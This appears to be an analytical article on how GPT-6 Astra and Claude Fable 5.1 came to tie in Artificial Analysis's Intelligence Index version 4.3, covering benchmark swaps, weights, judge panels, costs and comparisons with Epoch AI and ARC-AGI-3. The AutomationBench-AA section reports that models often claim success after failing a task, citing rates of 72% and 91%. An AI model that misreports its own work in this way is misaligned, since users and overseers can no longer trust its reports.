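Outsiders cannot inspect a private test, which is a practical drawback because tests contain many mistakes. In AA-LCR, a test that Artificial Analysis wrote itself, 16 answer keys were faulty, or 16% of the total. When the company revised AA-Omniscience in October, it again corrected questions that were ambiguous or wrong. AA-LCR is public, so anyone can compare its answers with the documents. For AA-Briefcase, the company has published only the grading prompts, the software that runs the models, and a fifth project as an unscored example. Outsiders can use these to see how the test works, but not to check whether the rubrics for the 91 scored tasks are correct.

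Forty percent of the index was private. AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, both written and run by Artificial Analysis, made up 30 points of that. The other 10 points came from CritPt, which was written by outside physicists and is graded on their own server.

AA-Briefcase's results are harder to check than GDPval-AA's because its tasks are private. Artificial Analysis runs both tests, and both measure office work, but Astra scored some 85 to 90 Elo points above Sol on AA-Briefcase and about 45 below it on GDPval-AA. An outsider could repeat some of GDPval-AA's public tasks and examine the files that each model produced. With AA-Briefcase, readers have to accept the company's explanation. The choice between the two tests also affects the ranking, since every 10% of weight that moves from GDPval-AA to AA-Briefcase adds about 0.65 points to Astra's lead over Sol.

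Another worry is that the language models judging AA-Briefcase may favor work that resembles their own. To guard against this, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies. The rubric judges are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. According to the version history, they stayed the same in version 4.3.1, later in September, when Artificial Analysis replaced the judges for the pairwise comparisons with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The version history does not name the earlier pairwise judges, which were in use when Astra moved up to second place and then to joint first. It describes the change as an update to current model versions, so the earlier judges probably came from the same three companies.

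One of the panel's three judges decides each rubric check, and the same judge handles that check for every model. This keeps the models' results comparable, but the other two judges cannot overrule a mistake. Artificial Analysis uses a majority vote of three judges for some of its other tests, such as one on medical records.

Even so, the arrangement works fairly well for comparing Fable 5.1 with Astra. If the Anthropic and OpenAI judges favor their own companies' models equally, the two biases cancel out, because each judge makes a third of the decisions. Meta and SpaceXAI have no judge on the panel, so their models would be at a disadvantage against both Fable and Astra. The panel also cannot correct a preference that all three judges share, such as one for longer reports. Such preferences should affect the rubric less than the pairwise comparisons, and Astra's improvement over Sol came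 partly from the rubric.

A single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judges every criterion in GDP.pdf, instead of a panel. With this test added, Luna graded 40% of the index. The top two models on GDP.pdf were also from OpenAI, which raises a concern about favoritism. The grading setup limits that risk, since Luna sees one criterion at a time and is not told which model wrote the answer. Surge AI's results are a better check. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge, OpenAI's Sol still finished ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, though by less than a point.

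## What version 4.3 changed and how the tie came about

Version 4.3 changed less of the index than version 4.2 had three days earlier. Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up 10% of the index, and τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, which makes up 5%. It left the weights unchanged. Fable 5.1 still lost four points and Astra two, mainly because Terminal-Bench 4.0 is much harder than its predecessor.

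### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench 2.1 had 89 tasks in areas such as software engineering, system administration and security. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* explains that this version repaired 28 tasks from version 2.0, and that no tasks remained unsolved afterwards. By September 2026 the test was saturated. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* lists Fable 5.1 first and second, with 91.4% at max effort and 91.0% at the next setting down, and Astra third, with 89.9% at high effort. Each model made 267 attempts, three per task, so Fable 5.1 succeeded on 244 at max effort and Astra on 240.

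Such a small difference is weak evidence of which model is better, and another evaluator found the opposite order. Astra scored 87.27% in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, while Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.02% for Fable. Fable's substitute models helped with 23 of the 267 attempts, and counting those attempts as failures lowers its score to 79.03%.

Terminal-Bench had already released a harder version 3.0 and reported that the best models solved only about 34% of its tasks. The index skipped that version, moving from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 4.0. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks in software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. It also has new limits on time and computing power, clearer instructions and better checks of the results.

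Artificial Analysis also changed the harness from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent, which it described as minimal and not tied to any developer's models. In Terminus 2, a model reviewed the state of the computer, planned a series of actions and repeated this up to 250 times. In mini-SWE-agent, it can take up to 500 steps and always has the full, unsummarized record of its work. By default, mini-SWE-agent stops any command after 30 seconds, so longer computations have to run in the background. Artificial Analysis used to allow at least two hours per task, but now applies each task's own time limit.

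The tasks, the limits and the harness all changed at once, so the fall in scores cannot be attributed to harder tasks alone. But the harness does not seem to explain Astra's lead over Sol. Both models scored about three percentage points lower in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, than in the index, and Artificial Analysis reported the same 19-point gap between them.

Astra scored 59.1% on the new test (117 of 198 attempts), Fable 5.1 52.0% (103), Claude Opus 5 49.0% (97) and Sol 39.9% (79). Astra's lead of 7.1 percentage points over Fable 5.1 is worth 0.7 index points, because the test makes up 10% of the index. The standard error of that lead from rerunning the same tasks is at most about 5 percentage points, and probably smaller, because a model tends to solve or fail the same task each time. Astra was therefore probably better on these 66 tasks, but the result is not conclusive.

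Models also had room to improve on the new test. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* is 67.2%, from Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. Terminal-Bench 4.1 keeps the 66 tasks but updates the programs that check the results, which suggests that some of 4.0's verdicts were wrong.

### AutomationBench-AA

τ³-Banking tested customer service at a fictional bank. The model had to find the right rule among about 700 policy documents and then make the correct changes to a customer's account. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Mini, played the customer and helped with the grading. Unlike the old terminal test, τ³-Banking was not saturated. The best score in Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* is 51.3%. The company's reasons for replacing it were that AutomationBench-AA covers a broader range of work and has private tasks.

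The new test comes from Zapier, a company whose software connects web applications to automate routine work. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) explains that Zapier based the tasks on workflows its customers had found difficult to set up. Zapier used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to generate the tasks, then made them harder by adding irrelevant records, misleading names and rules that override each other. To check that the tasks could be solved, Zapier gave models hints about which functions to use. With these hints, even a small model solved about 80% to 100% of the tasks.

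For each task, a model has to find the right functions in simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, with up to 50 turns and no help from a user. Code then checks only whether the right data ended up in the right places, not how the model got there or what it reports at the end. This is important because models often report success when they have failed. In Zapier's tests, Claude Opus 4.7, the best model at the time, did so in 72% of its failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 91%.

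Artificial Analysis added "AA" to the name because, unlike Zapier, it gives credit for partly completed tasks. It divides the checks into objectives, which the model must achieve, and guardrails, which are satisfied at the start and must stay that way. A task's score is the share of objectives achieved, or zero if the model breaks any guardrail.

Here is an invented example. A manager writes: "Northgate Cycles wants its March order in May instead. Check our order policy, make the change and tell the warehouse." The customer list also contains a company called Northgate Cycling, and the policy says that order changes must not go to the company-wide channel. The task has four objectives:

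- the order has the new delivery date
- the delivery calendar shows the same date
- the customer's record has a note about the change
- a message with the order number is in the warehouse channel

It also has two guardrails. Northgate Cycling's order must stay as it is, and no message may appear in the company-wide channel.

| What the model does | Objectives achieved | Guardrails broken | Score | Completed in full |
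|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes all the changes correctly | 4 of 4 | 0 | 100% | Yes |
| Leaves out the note | 3 of 4 | 0 | 75% | No |
| Makes all the changes, but also moves Northgate Cycling's order | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0% | No |
| Does nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0% | No |

If four workflows ended in these four ways, their average score would be 44%, which is the figure the index would use. Zapier's original rule would give 25%, the share of workflows completed in full.

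The real tasks have more checks, and Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports nearly 12,000 across the 657 workflows, or about 18 each. A model can lose a large part of its score by breaking guardrails. In July, Claude Fable 5 achieved 73% of its objectives but scored 48.6%, which still put it in first place. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon achieves 94% of its objectives and scores 77.8%. Avoiding violations is not enough by itself for a high score. Some small models, such as Gemma 3 27B, average no violations, presumably because they change very little.

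In the September announcement, Astra led with 68.5%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 66.7% and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, with 62.2%. Astra completed 41.6% of the workflows in full, compared with 32.1% for Fable 5.1 and 28.3% for Opus 5. Its lead over Fable 5.1 in full completions is 62 workflows, or 9.5 percentage points. Each model attempts each workflow only once, but the gap is still more than three times its standard error, so this lead is less likely to be due to chance than Astra's lead on the terminal test.

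### The weights

The balance between categories was the same as in version 4.2.

| Category | Component | Weight in version 4.3 | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (30%) | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Yes |
| | GDPval-AA v2 | 10% | No |
| | AutomationBench-AA (new) | 5% | Yes |
| Coding (20%) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (new) | 10% | No |
| | SciCode | 10% | No |
| General (30%) | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | Yes |
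| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | 10% | No |
| | AA-LCR v1.1 | 5% | No |
| Scientific reasoning (20%) | Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | No |
| | CritPt | 10% | Solutions |

The private share rose from 40% to 45%, because τ³-Banking was public and the 657 workflows are private. Zapier has published a separate set of 600 tasks, but Artificial Analysis does not use it for the index. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public, has twice the weight of AutomationBench-AA and accounted for most of the fall in the two leading scores.

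### From 57 and 55 to 53 and 53

The terminal test accounts for almost all of Fable 5.1's loss. The model's score on the test fell by 39.4 percentage points, from 91.4% to 52.0%. Because the test has a weight of 10%, that drop lowered the model's index score by 3.9 points.

Astra lost fewer points. The written results don't include its score on the old test at max effort, the setting used for the tie, but it was at most 89.9%, since a higher score would have put it in the top three. It was probably not much lower, since Vals AI measured 87.27% and Snorkel AI lists 87.4%. A drop from 89.9% to 59.1% would lower Astra's index score by 3.1 points, and a drop from 87% would lower it by 2.8.

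For the other replacement, the written results leave out both models' banking scores and Fable 5.1's score on AutomationBench-AA. The available figures still set limits:

- Third place on τ³-Banking is 50.5%, and neither model is in the top three. Each therefore scored at most 50.5%, worth 2.5 index points.
- Astra's 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA is worth 3.4 points, so it gained at least 0.9 points from the replacement.
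- Fable 5.1 scored at least 32.1% on AutomationBench-AA, because every workflow completed in full counts as 100% and no workflow counts as less than zero. It scored at most 68.5%, because Astra led. That is worth between 1.6 and 3.4 points.

The upper limit for Fable 5.1 is probably lower, at about 60%, or 3.0 points. On 9 September Artificial Analysis listed Sol at 60%, directly after GLM-5.3, so Fable 5.1 scored no higher than Sol if that list is a complete ranking.

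The overall scores narrow the ranges further. Fable 5.1's displayed score fell from 57 to 53, which means an actual fall of between three and five points, and the terminal test accounts for a fall of 3.9 points. Unless another component changed a lot, Fable 5.1 gained or lost no more than about 0.9 points when AutomationBench-AA replaced the banking test. By the same reasoning, Astra gained no more than about 2.3 points, which would mean its banking score was at least 23%.

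| | Old score | New score | Index points before | Index points after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, terminal test | 91.4% | 52.0% | 9.1 | 5.2 | −3.9 |
| Astra, terminal test | At most 89.9% | 59.1% | At most 9.0 | 5.9 | About −3 |
| Fable 5.1, banking to workflows | At most 50.5% | 32.1% to 68.5% | At most 2.5 | 1.6 to 3.4 | −0.9 to +0.9 |
| Astra, banking to workflows | About 23% to 50.5% | 68.5% | 1.1 to 2.5 | 3.4 | +0.9 to +2.3 |

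Astra also lost about 0.2 points on GDP.pdf, so its total loss was at most about 2.4 points. That is consistent with the displayed fall from 55 to 53.

The Terminal-Bench upgrade was only one cause of the tie. Fable 5.1 led Astra by at least 1.5 percentage points on the old version and trailed by 7.1 on the new one. That change cut Fable 5.1's index lead of about two points by 0.9 to 1.1 points. If Artificial Analysis had upgraded only Terminal-Bench, Fable 5.1 would probably have stayed about a point ahead.

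The remaining point is harder to trace. A plausible explanation is that Astra was well behind Fable 5.1 on the banking test, so removing the test helped it. This would fit the launch-day results, in which Astra trailed Sol outside AA-Omniscience. If the two models had instead been level on the banking test, Fable 5.1 would have lost the point only by scoring as low as about 46% on AutomationBench-AA, which is possible but unlikely because its predecessor scored 48.6% in July. Fable 5.1 may also have kept a small lead that disappeared in rounding.

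Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* contains a slight hint of such a lead. It compares the models under version 4.3.2, where they still have 53 points each. The page appears to list entries from the highest score to the lowest, and it places Fable 5.1 before Astra. At their second-highest effort levels, Fable 5.1 scores 53 and Astra 52. At medium effort, Astra leads by 50 to 49.

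Opus 5 followed the tied models with 51, ahead of Fable 5 with 50, Muse Spark 1.3 with 48 and Sol with 47. The best open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, were Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and GLM-5.3, with 44 each. The new terminal test accounted for 1.9 points of Astra's lead over Sol.

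## Where GPT-6 Astra gained and lost against GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1

Two tests account for about three-quarters of Astra's six-point lead over Sol in version 4.3. Terminal-Bench 4.0 contributed 1.9 points, and AA-Omniscience contributed about 2.5, mostly because Astra gave far fewer wrong answers on that test. The contributions in the table are the published differences multiplied by each test's weight. They use the results Artificial Analysis gave on 9 September, or the more exact figures from 7 September where they exist.

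| Component | Astra compared with Sol | Weight | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 49% against 8% | 5% | +2.05 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 59.1% against 39.9% | 10% | +1.92 |
| AA-Briefcase | About 90 Elo points higher (+4.5%) | 15% | +0.68 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 68.5% against 60% | 5% | +0.43 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 4 percentage points higher | 10% | +0.40 |
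| GDP.pdf | 31% against 27% | 10% | +0.40 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | About 45 Elo points lower (−2.25%) | 10% | −0.23 |
| Total of the above | | 65% | +5.65 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, SciCode, AA-LCR | Not in the written results | 35% | About −1 to +1.7 |

For the two Elo entries, every 20 points of difference count as one percentage point.

The last row shows what remains of Astra's overall lead after the other rows are subtracted. Because of rounding, that overall lead could be anywhere from five to seven points, and rounding in the test results adds up to 0.3 points of uncertainty. Astra's average on the last four tests was therefore close to Sol's, between about three percentage points below it and about five above, though Astra may have made a large gain on one test and lost it on another.

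### Fewer wrong answers

The questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) come from academic and industry sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Sol's hallucination rate at max effort was 92%, meaning that it nearly always gave a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one. Astra's rate was 51%.

The following example assumes that Sol answers half of the questions correctly:

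| Out of 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Astra | 54 | 23 | 23 |

Astra gives half as many wrong answers. Of the 23 wrong answers it avoids, four become correct answers and 19 become partial answers or refusals to guess. Artificial Analysis pointed out that some models lose accuracy when they reduce hallucinations, but Astra did not.

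It is debatable whether such a change should count for two points in an index of intelligence. A developer can earn most of these points by training a model to decline more often, without teaching it anything new. But a confident mistake is usually worse than no answer for a person who relies on the model, and some developers who commented on the September revisions considered the non-hallucination component the most useful part of the index. Without it, and with the other weights scaled up to total 100%, Astra would have led Sol by about four points instead of six.

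### Why the scores were equal on launch day

On launch day, under Artificial Analysis's June weights, Astra's gain on AA-Omniscience was worth about two points, and losses on other tests canceled it out. Most of these losses probably came from the agent tests. People who compared the launch-day charts reported scores of 51 for Astra and 58 for Sol on the company's separate Agentic Index. If that index combined GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking in proportion to their weights of 20% and 14%, the seven-point gap lowered Astra's Intelligence Index score by 2.4 points relative to Sol's, slightly more than the gain from AA-Omniscience.

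If GDPval-AA accounted for about half a point of that, Astra scored about 14 percentage points below Sol on the banking test. That deficit would also partly explain why Astra's lead grew from four points to six in version 4.3. At its reduced weight of 5%, the banking test would still have lowered Astra's score relative to Sol's by 0.7 points, whereas its replacement, AutomationBench-AA, raised it by 0.4.

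### Fewer turns on GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA is the only test in the index on which Artificial Analysis reported a lower overall result for Astra than for Sol. The test uses OpenAI's public dataset of 220 tasks from 44 occupations. One task asks for a stage plot, a diagram of where performers and their equipment go, for an act that plays at several venues. Models can search the web, run code and look at images before they submit their files. Astra's deficit of 45 Elo points means that the judges should prefer its files to Sol's about 44% of the time.

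Astra also did much less work per task, averaging 24 turns at max effort, while Sol averaged 45 and both Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 60. A turn is one response from the model, usually with a command or a search, followed by the result. Astra was submitting its files early rather than running out of turns, since the limit is 250.

The obvious explanation for Astra's lower GDPval-AA rating is that it spent fewer turns checking and formatting its files. AA-Briefcase offers some support, since presentation was the only part of that test on which Astra did worse than Sol. The difference in grading may also matter. GDPval-AA has no rubric, so good formatting can outweigh a more accurate calculation. Artificial Analysis reported both the low number of turns and the lower rating but did not claim that one caused the other. Running Astra again with an instruction to review its files before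 submitting them would test the explanation directly, but Artificial Analysis has not published such a test.

The loss on GDPval-AA had little effect on the September ranking because the test made up only 10% of the index by then. Version 5.0 of the index dropped the test, according to Artificial Analysis's version history.

### Where Fable 5.1 stayed ahead

When Artificial Analysis announced the tie, it noted that Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on AA-Briefcase and SciCode. The text of the announcement gives no figures for either test, but Astra's leads on other tests indicate how much Fable had to make up. Astra gained 0.7 points over Fable on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 0.5 to 0.7 on GDP.pdf, depending on which of its two published scores is used. It gained at least another 0.4 on AutomationBench-AA if Fable scored no higher than Sol's 60%. On that assumption, Astra led by at least 1.6 points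 across these three tests, and since the totals were level, Fable must have won back a similar amount on the others.

AA-Briefcase alone is unlikely to have been enough, since it probably gave Fable no more than 0.75 points. A lead of five percentage points on SciCode would have added 0.5. Fable's predecessor was far ahead on GDPval-AA in June, so that benchmark could have accounted for the rest.

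Fable's reported win on SciCode is less secure than the one on AA-Briefcase. In October, Artificial Analysis's page for Astra marked SciCode and CritPt as "under review", and version 5.0 of the index removed SciCode but kept AA-Briefcase at a 15% weight.

### Cost and token use

Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same basic prices, so Astra cost less per task ($3.26 against $7.63) because it used fewer tokens. At max effort, Astra produced 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000. At $50 per million, that output cost $1.35 for Astra and $3.90 for Fable, which explains $2.55 of the $4.37 difference. Most of the remaining $1.82 must come from input. An agent normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so finishing in fewer turns also reduces the input cost.

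The comparison with Sol is less favorable because Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much. Both models had the same 90% discount on cached input, the part of the conversation that the provider has already processed. If Astra had used the same tokens as Sol, its tasks would have cost 2.5 times as much. They cost about 1.6 times as much, so Astra used roughly a third fewer tokens, weighted by price.

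Under version 4.1.1, this saving looked unimpressive because Astra cost about 76% more per task than Sol for the same score. Version 4.3 made the price increase easier to justify.

The cost per task also depends on the mix of tests in the index, because Artificial Analysis calculates the average cost of a task in each test and weights these averages in the same way as the scores. When weight moves to a test with long tasks, the cost per task rises even if the model's behavior does not change. This is probably the main reason the figure roughly doubled for both Astra and Fable 5.1, since version 4.2 added the long projects of AA-Briefcase. The 57% saving is specific to the new mix, but it was almost the same under the old one, which suggests that it does not depend on a single test.

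Running the index on Astra at max effort cost $3,013 on launch day and produced 42 million output tokens, compared with a median of 62 million for models in its price range.

### Effort levels

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the version 4.3 scores of both models at six settings:

| Setting | Astra | Sol | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 53 | 47 | 6 |
| Xhigh | 53 | 44 | 9 |
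| High | 51 | 42 | 9 |
| Medium | 50 | 39 | 11 |
| Low | 46 | 34 | 12 |
| No reasoning | 45 | 28 | 17 |

Astra's six-point headline lead over Sol is its smallest at any of the six reasoning settings. Sol depended much more on long reasoning, gaining 19 points between its lowest and highest settings, while Astra gained eight. A customer who switched from Sol at max to Astra at low would lose only one point and pay $0.82 per task instead of about $2.04. The second price is implied by the company's statement that Astra at max was about 60% more expensive than Sol. Sol's cheapest setting cost $0.26 per task, less than any Astra setting, but scored only 34.

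Artificial Analysis made the broader claim that every reasoning level of Astra was on the cost frontier, meaning that no other model scored at least as high for less money. Critics objected that the company showed Astra at six effort levels but nearly every other model only at its highest, which is usually its most expensive. This gave Astra more chances to appear on the frontier, and a cheaper setting of a rival model might have displaced one of Astra's.

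The objection is reasonable for models from companies such as Meta and SpaceXAI, if Artificial Analysis tested them at only one setting. It is weaker for Astra's closest rivals, Sol and Fable 5.1, because Artificial Analysis tested them at several settings too. It doesn't affect the comparison of Astra and Fable 5.1 at max effort.

Critics also pointed out that developers divide text into tokens differently, so the same answer can take more tokens with one company's model than with another's. This affects the frontier for output tokens, on which Astra also held every place from low to max. Cost avoids this problem because it reflects what the customer pays.

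The cost frontier implies that Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra before rounding, by less than a point. On 7 September, Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5.1 on the frontier at both max and xhigh, with a displayed score of 53 each time. Astra cost far less, so Fable could not have been on the frontier unless its exact score was higher. This is stronger evidence than the order of entries on the company's comparison page, but a lead of that size is within the margin of error.

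### The Coding Agent Index

The company's other main ranking, the Coding Agent Index, tests models in the products that programmers use. Astra ran in Codex and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, a news brief based on the company's original launch-day article, reports 67 for Astra and 70 for Fable 5.1. Astra was already competitive on this index when it was still level with Sol on the Intelligence Index. Astra roughly matched the older Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost.

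By 9 September the two leaders were tied at 62. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three changes in between, all part of version 1.5 of that index:

- Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, as in the Intelligence Index.
- DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software engineering tasks, received updated environments and a separate check of the code that the agent submits.
- SWE-Atlas-QnA, which asks 124 questions about how existing code works, adopted the grading method of its creator, Scale AI, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge.

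Each test makes up a third of the index, so three percentage points on one test are worth one index point.

| Test | Astra | Sol | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 56% | 37% | +6.3 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 62% | 54% | +2.7 |
| DeepSWE | 68% | 72% | −1.3 |
| Published index score | 62 | 55 | +7 |

The contributions add up to 7.7 rather than 7 because the published scores are rounded. Astra's lead over Sol came largely from the terminal test, even more than in the Intelligence Index. Sol still did better on DeepSWE.

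The new terminal test could also account for the whole tie with Fable 5.1. In the Intelligence Index runs, the change of test version shifted the gap between the two models by at least 8.6 percentage points in Astra's favor. With a weight of one third, the same shift would amount to about 2.9 points, nearly the three points that separated the models on launch day. This is only an estimate, because Codex and Claude Code are different harnesses from those in the Intelligence Index, and the company has not published Fable's results on the three tests in text form.

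The other two changes must have had an effect as well. If Astra scored about 90% on the old terminal test in Codex, as it did in the Intelligence Index, its fall to 56% would have lowered its Coding Agent Index score by 11 points, but that score fell by only five. Its scores on DeepSWE and SWE-Atlas-QnA must therefore have risen by a combined 20 percentage points or nearly so, even though the model was the same. The new grading of SWE-Atlas-QnA is a likely cause.

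Astra cost $7.09 per coding task at max effort, about 40% less than Fable 5.1, 30% less than Opus 5 and 15% more than Sol. It used a third as many tokens as Sol at two and a half times the price per token, so it would have cost about 17% less than Sol if both models had used the same mix of tokens. Astra must have saved mainly on the cheapest kind, probably cached input, which cost a tenth of the normal input price.

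## How other evaluators ranked GPT-6 Astra

Other evaluators found Astra better than Sol, so the launch-day tie between the two in the Intelligence Index differed from most other results. They agreed much less on whether Astra was also better than Fable 5.1.

Three sets of results were public by the end of 3 September, the day before Artificial Analysis released version 4.2. Epoch AI's index combines results from dozens of tests. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the foundation's own set of puzzle games. OpenAI's launch announcement includes tables of results.

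| Measurement | Who ran the tests | Astra against Sol | Astra against Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | The index's publisher | 61.2 to 60.9 | 61.2 to 65.7 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | The index's publisher and outside evaluators | 166 to 162 | 166 to 164 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | The test's creator | 62.7% to 7.8% | No result for Fable 5.1 |
| Launch announcement | Astra's developer and outside evaluators | Ahead on 33 of 33 measures | Ahead on 14 of 16 measures |

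The decimals in the first row come from OpenAI's tables, so Fable 5.1's five-point lead was 4.5 points before rounding. Artificial Analysis was not completely alone in its view of Astra, since LeMagIT reported that Vals AI had not found a major advance either.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same tests, with weights it has chosen in advance. The Epoch Capabilities Index can compare models that took different tests, because it estimates how hard each test is as well as how capable each model is. The approach, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams. It rests on one formula:

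expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, its score on the index. D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, which determines how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all three values together from the results of many models on many tests, then sets the scale, which has no maximum, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

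On a test with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.21, a model with 166 points should score 78% and a model with 162 points 60%. With a slope of 0.08, the expected scores are 62% and 54%. An easy test hardly separates the two models even with a steep slope. For ARC-AGI, an older puzzle test with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, the formula predicts 98.7% and 97.0%. OpenAI reported 98.5% for Astra and 97.5% for Sol.

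Astra scored 166 on the index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. The group posted about Astra's result on X on launch day, and developers discussing the Artificial Analysis score noticed that the two indexes differed. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Astra's four-point lead over the eight-week-old Sol equals between three and four months of progress.

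Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is less certain than its lead over Sol. In a table from before Fable 5.1's release, Epoch AI gave Sol a score of 161.1, with a 90% interval from 158.7 to 164.4. If the intervals for Astra and Fable 5.1 are about as wide and the errors are independent, there is about a 95% chance that Astra is really ahead of Sol and about an 80% chance that it is really ahead of Fable 5.1. Some of the error is probably common to all three models, which would raise both probabilities.

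The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement with Artificial Analysis about Sol. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests. Epoch runs 13 of them itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developers' own figures for 14 older ones. Several tests on the list cover mathematics. Astra did especially well in that subject, and the Intelligence Index had no dedicated test of it. Astra did worst on GDPval-AA and probably on the banking test, which together made up a third of version 4.1.1 of the index. Epoch's list includes neither, although it includes the original GDPval.

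Epoch's index also has weaknesses. A model needs only four suitable test results to get a score, so a score published on launch day may rest on a small share of the index's tests. The index also uses each model's best result at any setting, which may favor models tested at many settings. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize for particular tests and may publish only flattering results. It relies on its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the effect of selective publication.

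Epoch AI also calculates scores for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, each score uses only the tests in that field but keeps the main index's estimates of difficulty and slope. Astra's record mathematics score of 170 means that it did as well on the mathematics tests as expected of a model with an overall score of 170.

The exact value of that record is uncertain because Astra scored close to the maximum on one of the main tests. Its 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41. If the test had a slope of 0.1, one more mistake would have lowered the capability implied by this test alone by about seven points. The overall estimate would have changed less because it also uses other mathematics tests. Zeeb (2026) also notes in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* that OpenAI funded FrontierMath.

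In software engineering, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164. Launch-day commenters noted that Astra also trailed even the older Fable 5 on MirrorCode, one of Epoch's own coding tests. These results fit Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models tended to do better in software engineering, and worse in mathematics, than their overall scores suggested. An index with more coding and less mathematics could therefore reverse Astra's two-point overall lead over Fable 5.1.

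### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The model has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model that solves every level by trial and error can still score badly.

ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses on its semi-private set of games. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models, while the Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer built for managing long conversations.

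| Effort level | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| No reasoning | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

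OpenAI's launch announcement used the 99.9% figure. The scores differ between the two harnesses because the model can remember different amounts in each. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how the official harness worked at the time. After every action, it discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, and had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, which left the model with less and less of its history.

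OpenAI changed two settings. The model kept its earlier reasoning, and when the conversation grew too long, the software summarized it (a method called compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used a sixth as many output tokens. The Provider Adapter makes the same two changes.

Astra's results in the standard harness fit this explanation. Its score rose as reasoning effort increased from low to max, but it scored higher with no reasoning than at low effort. Without reasoning, it may have done better because it put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness keeps. In the Provider Adapter, the effort level made almost no difference.

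The harness does not explain Astra's lead over Sol, which is large either way. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. With retained reasoning and compaction, Astra scored 98.6% at max effort on the semi-private games, while Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which had been easier for Sol in the standard harness. But TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% in one harness and Sol's 7.8% in the other. OpenAI's table makes the same comparison, with a footnote saying that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness.

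Which harness is fairer depends on the purpose of the test. The standard harness tests models from different developers under identical conditions. OpenAI objects that these conditions handicap a model trained to keep its reasoning, and that customers use its models with both features switched on. ARC Prize now publishes both results for this reason.

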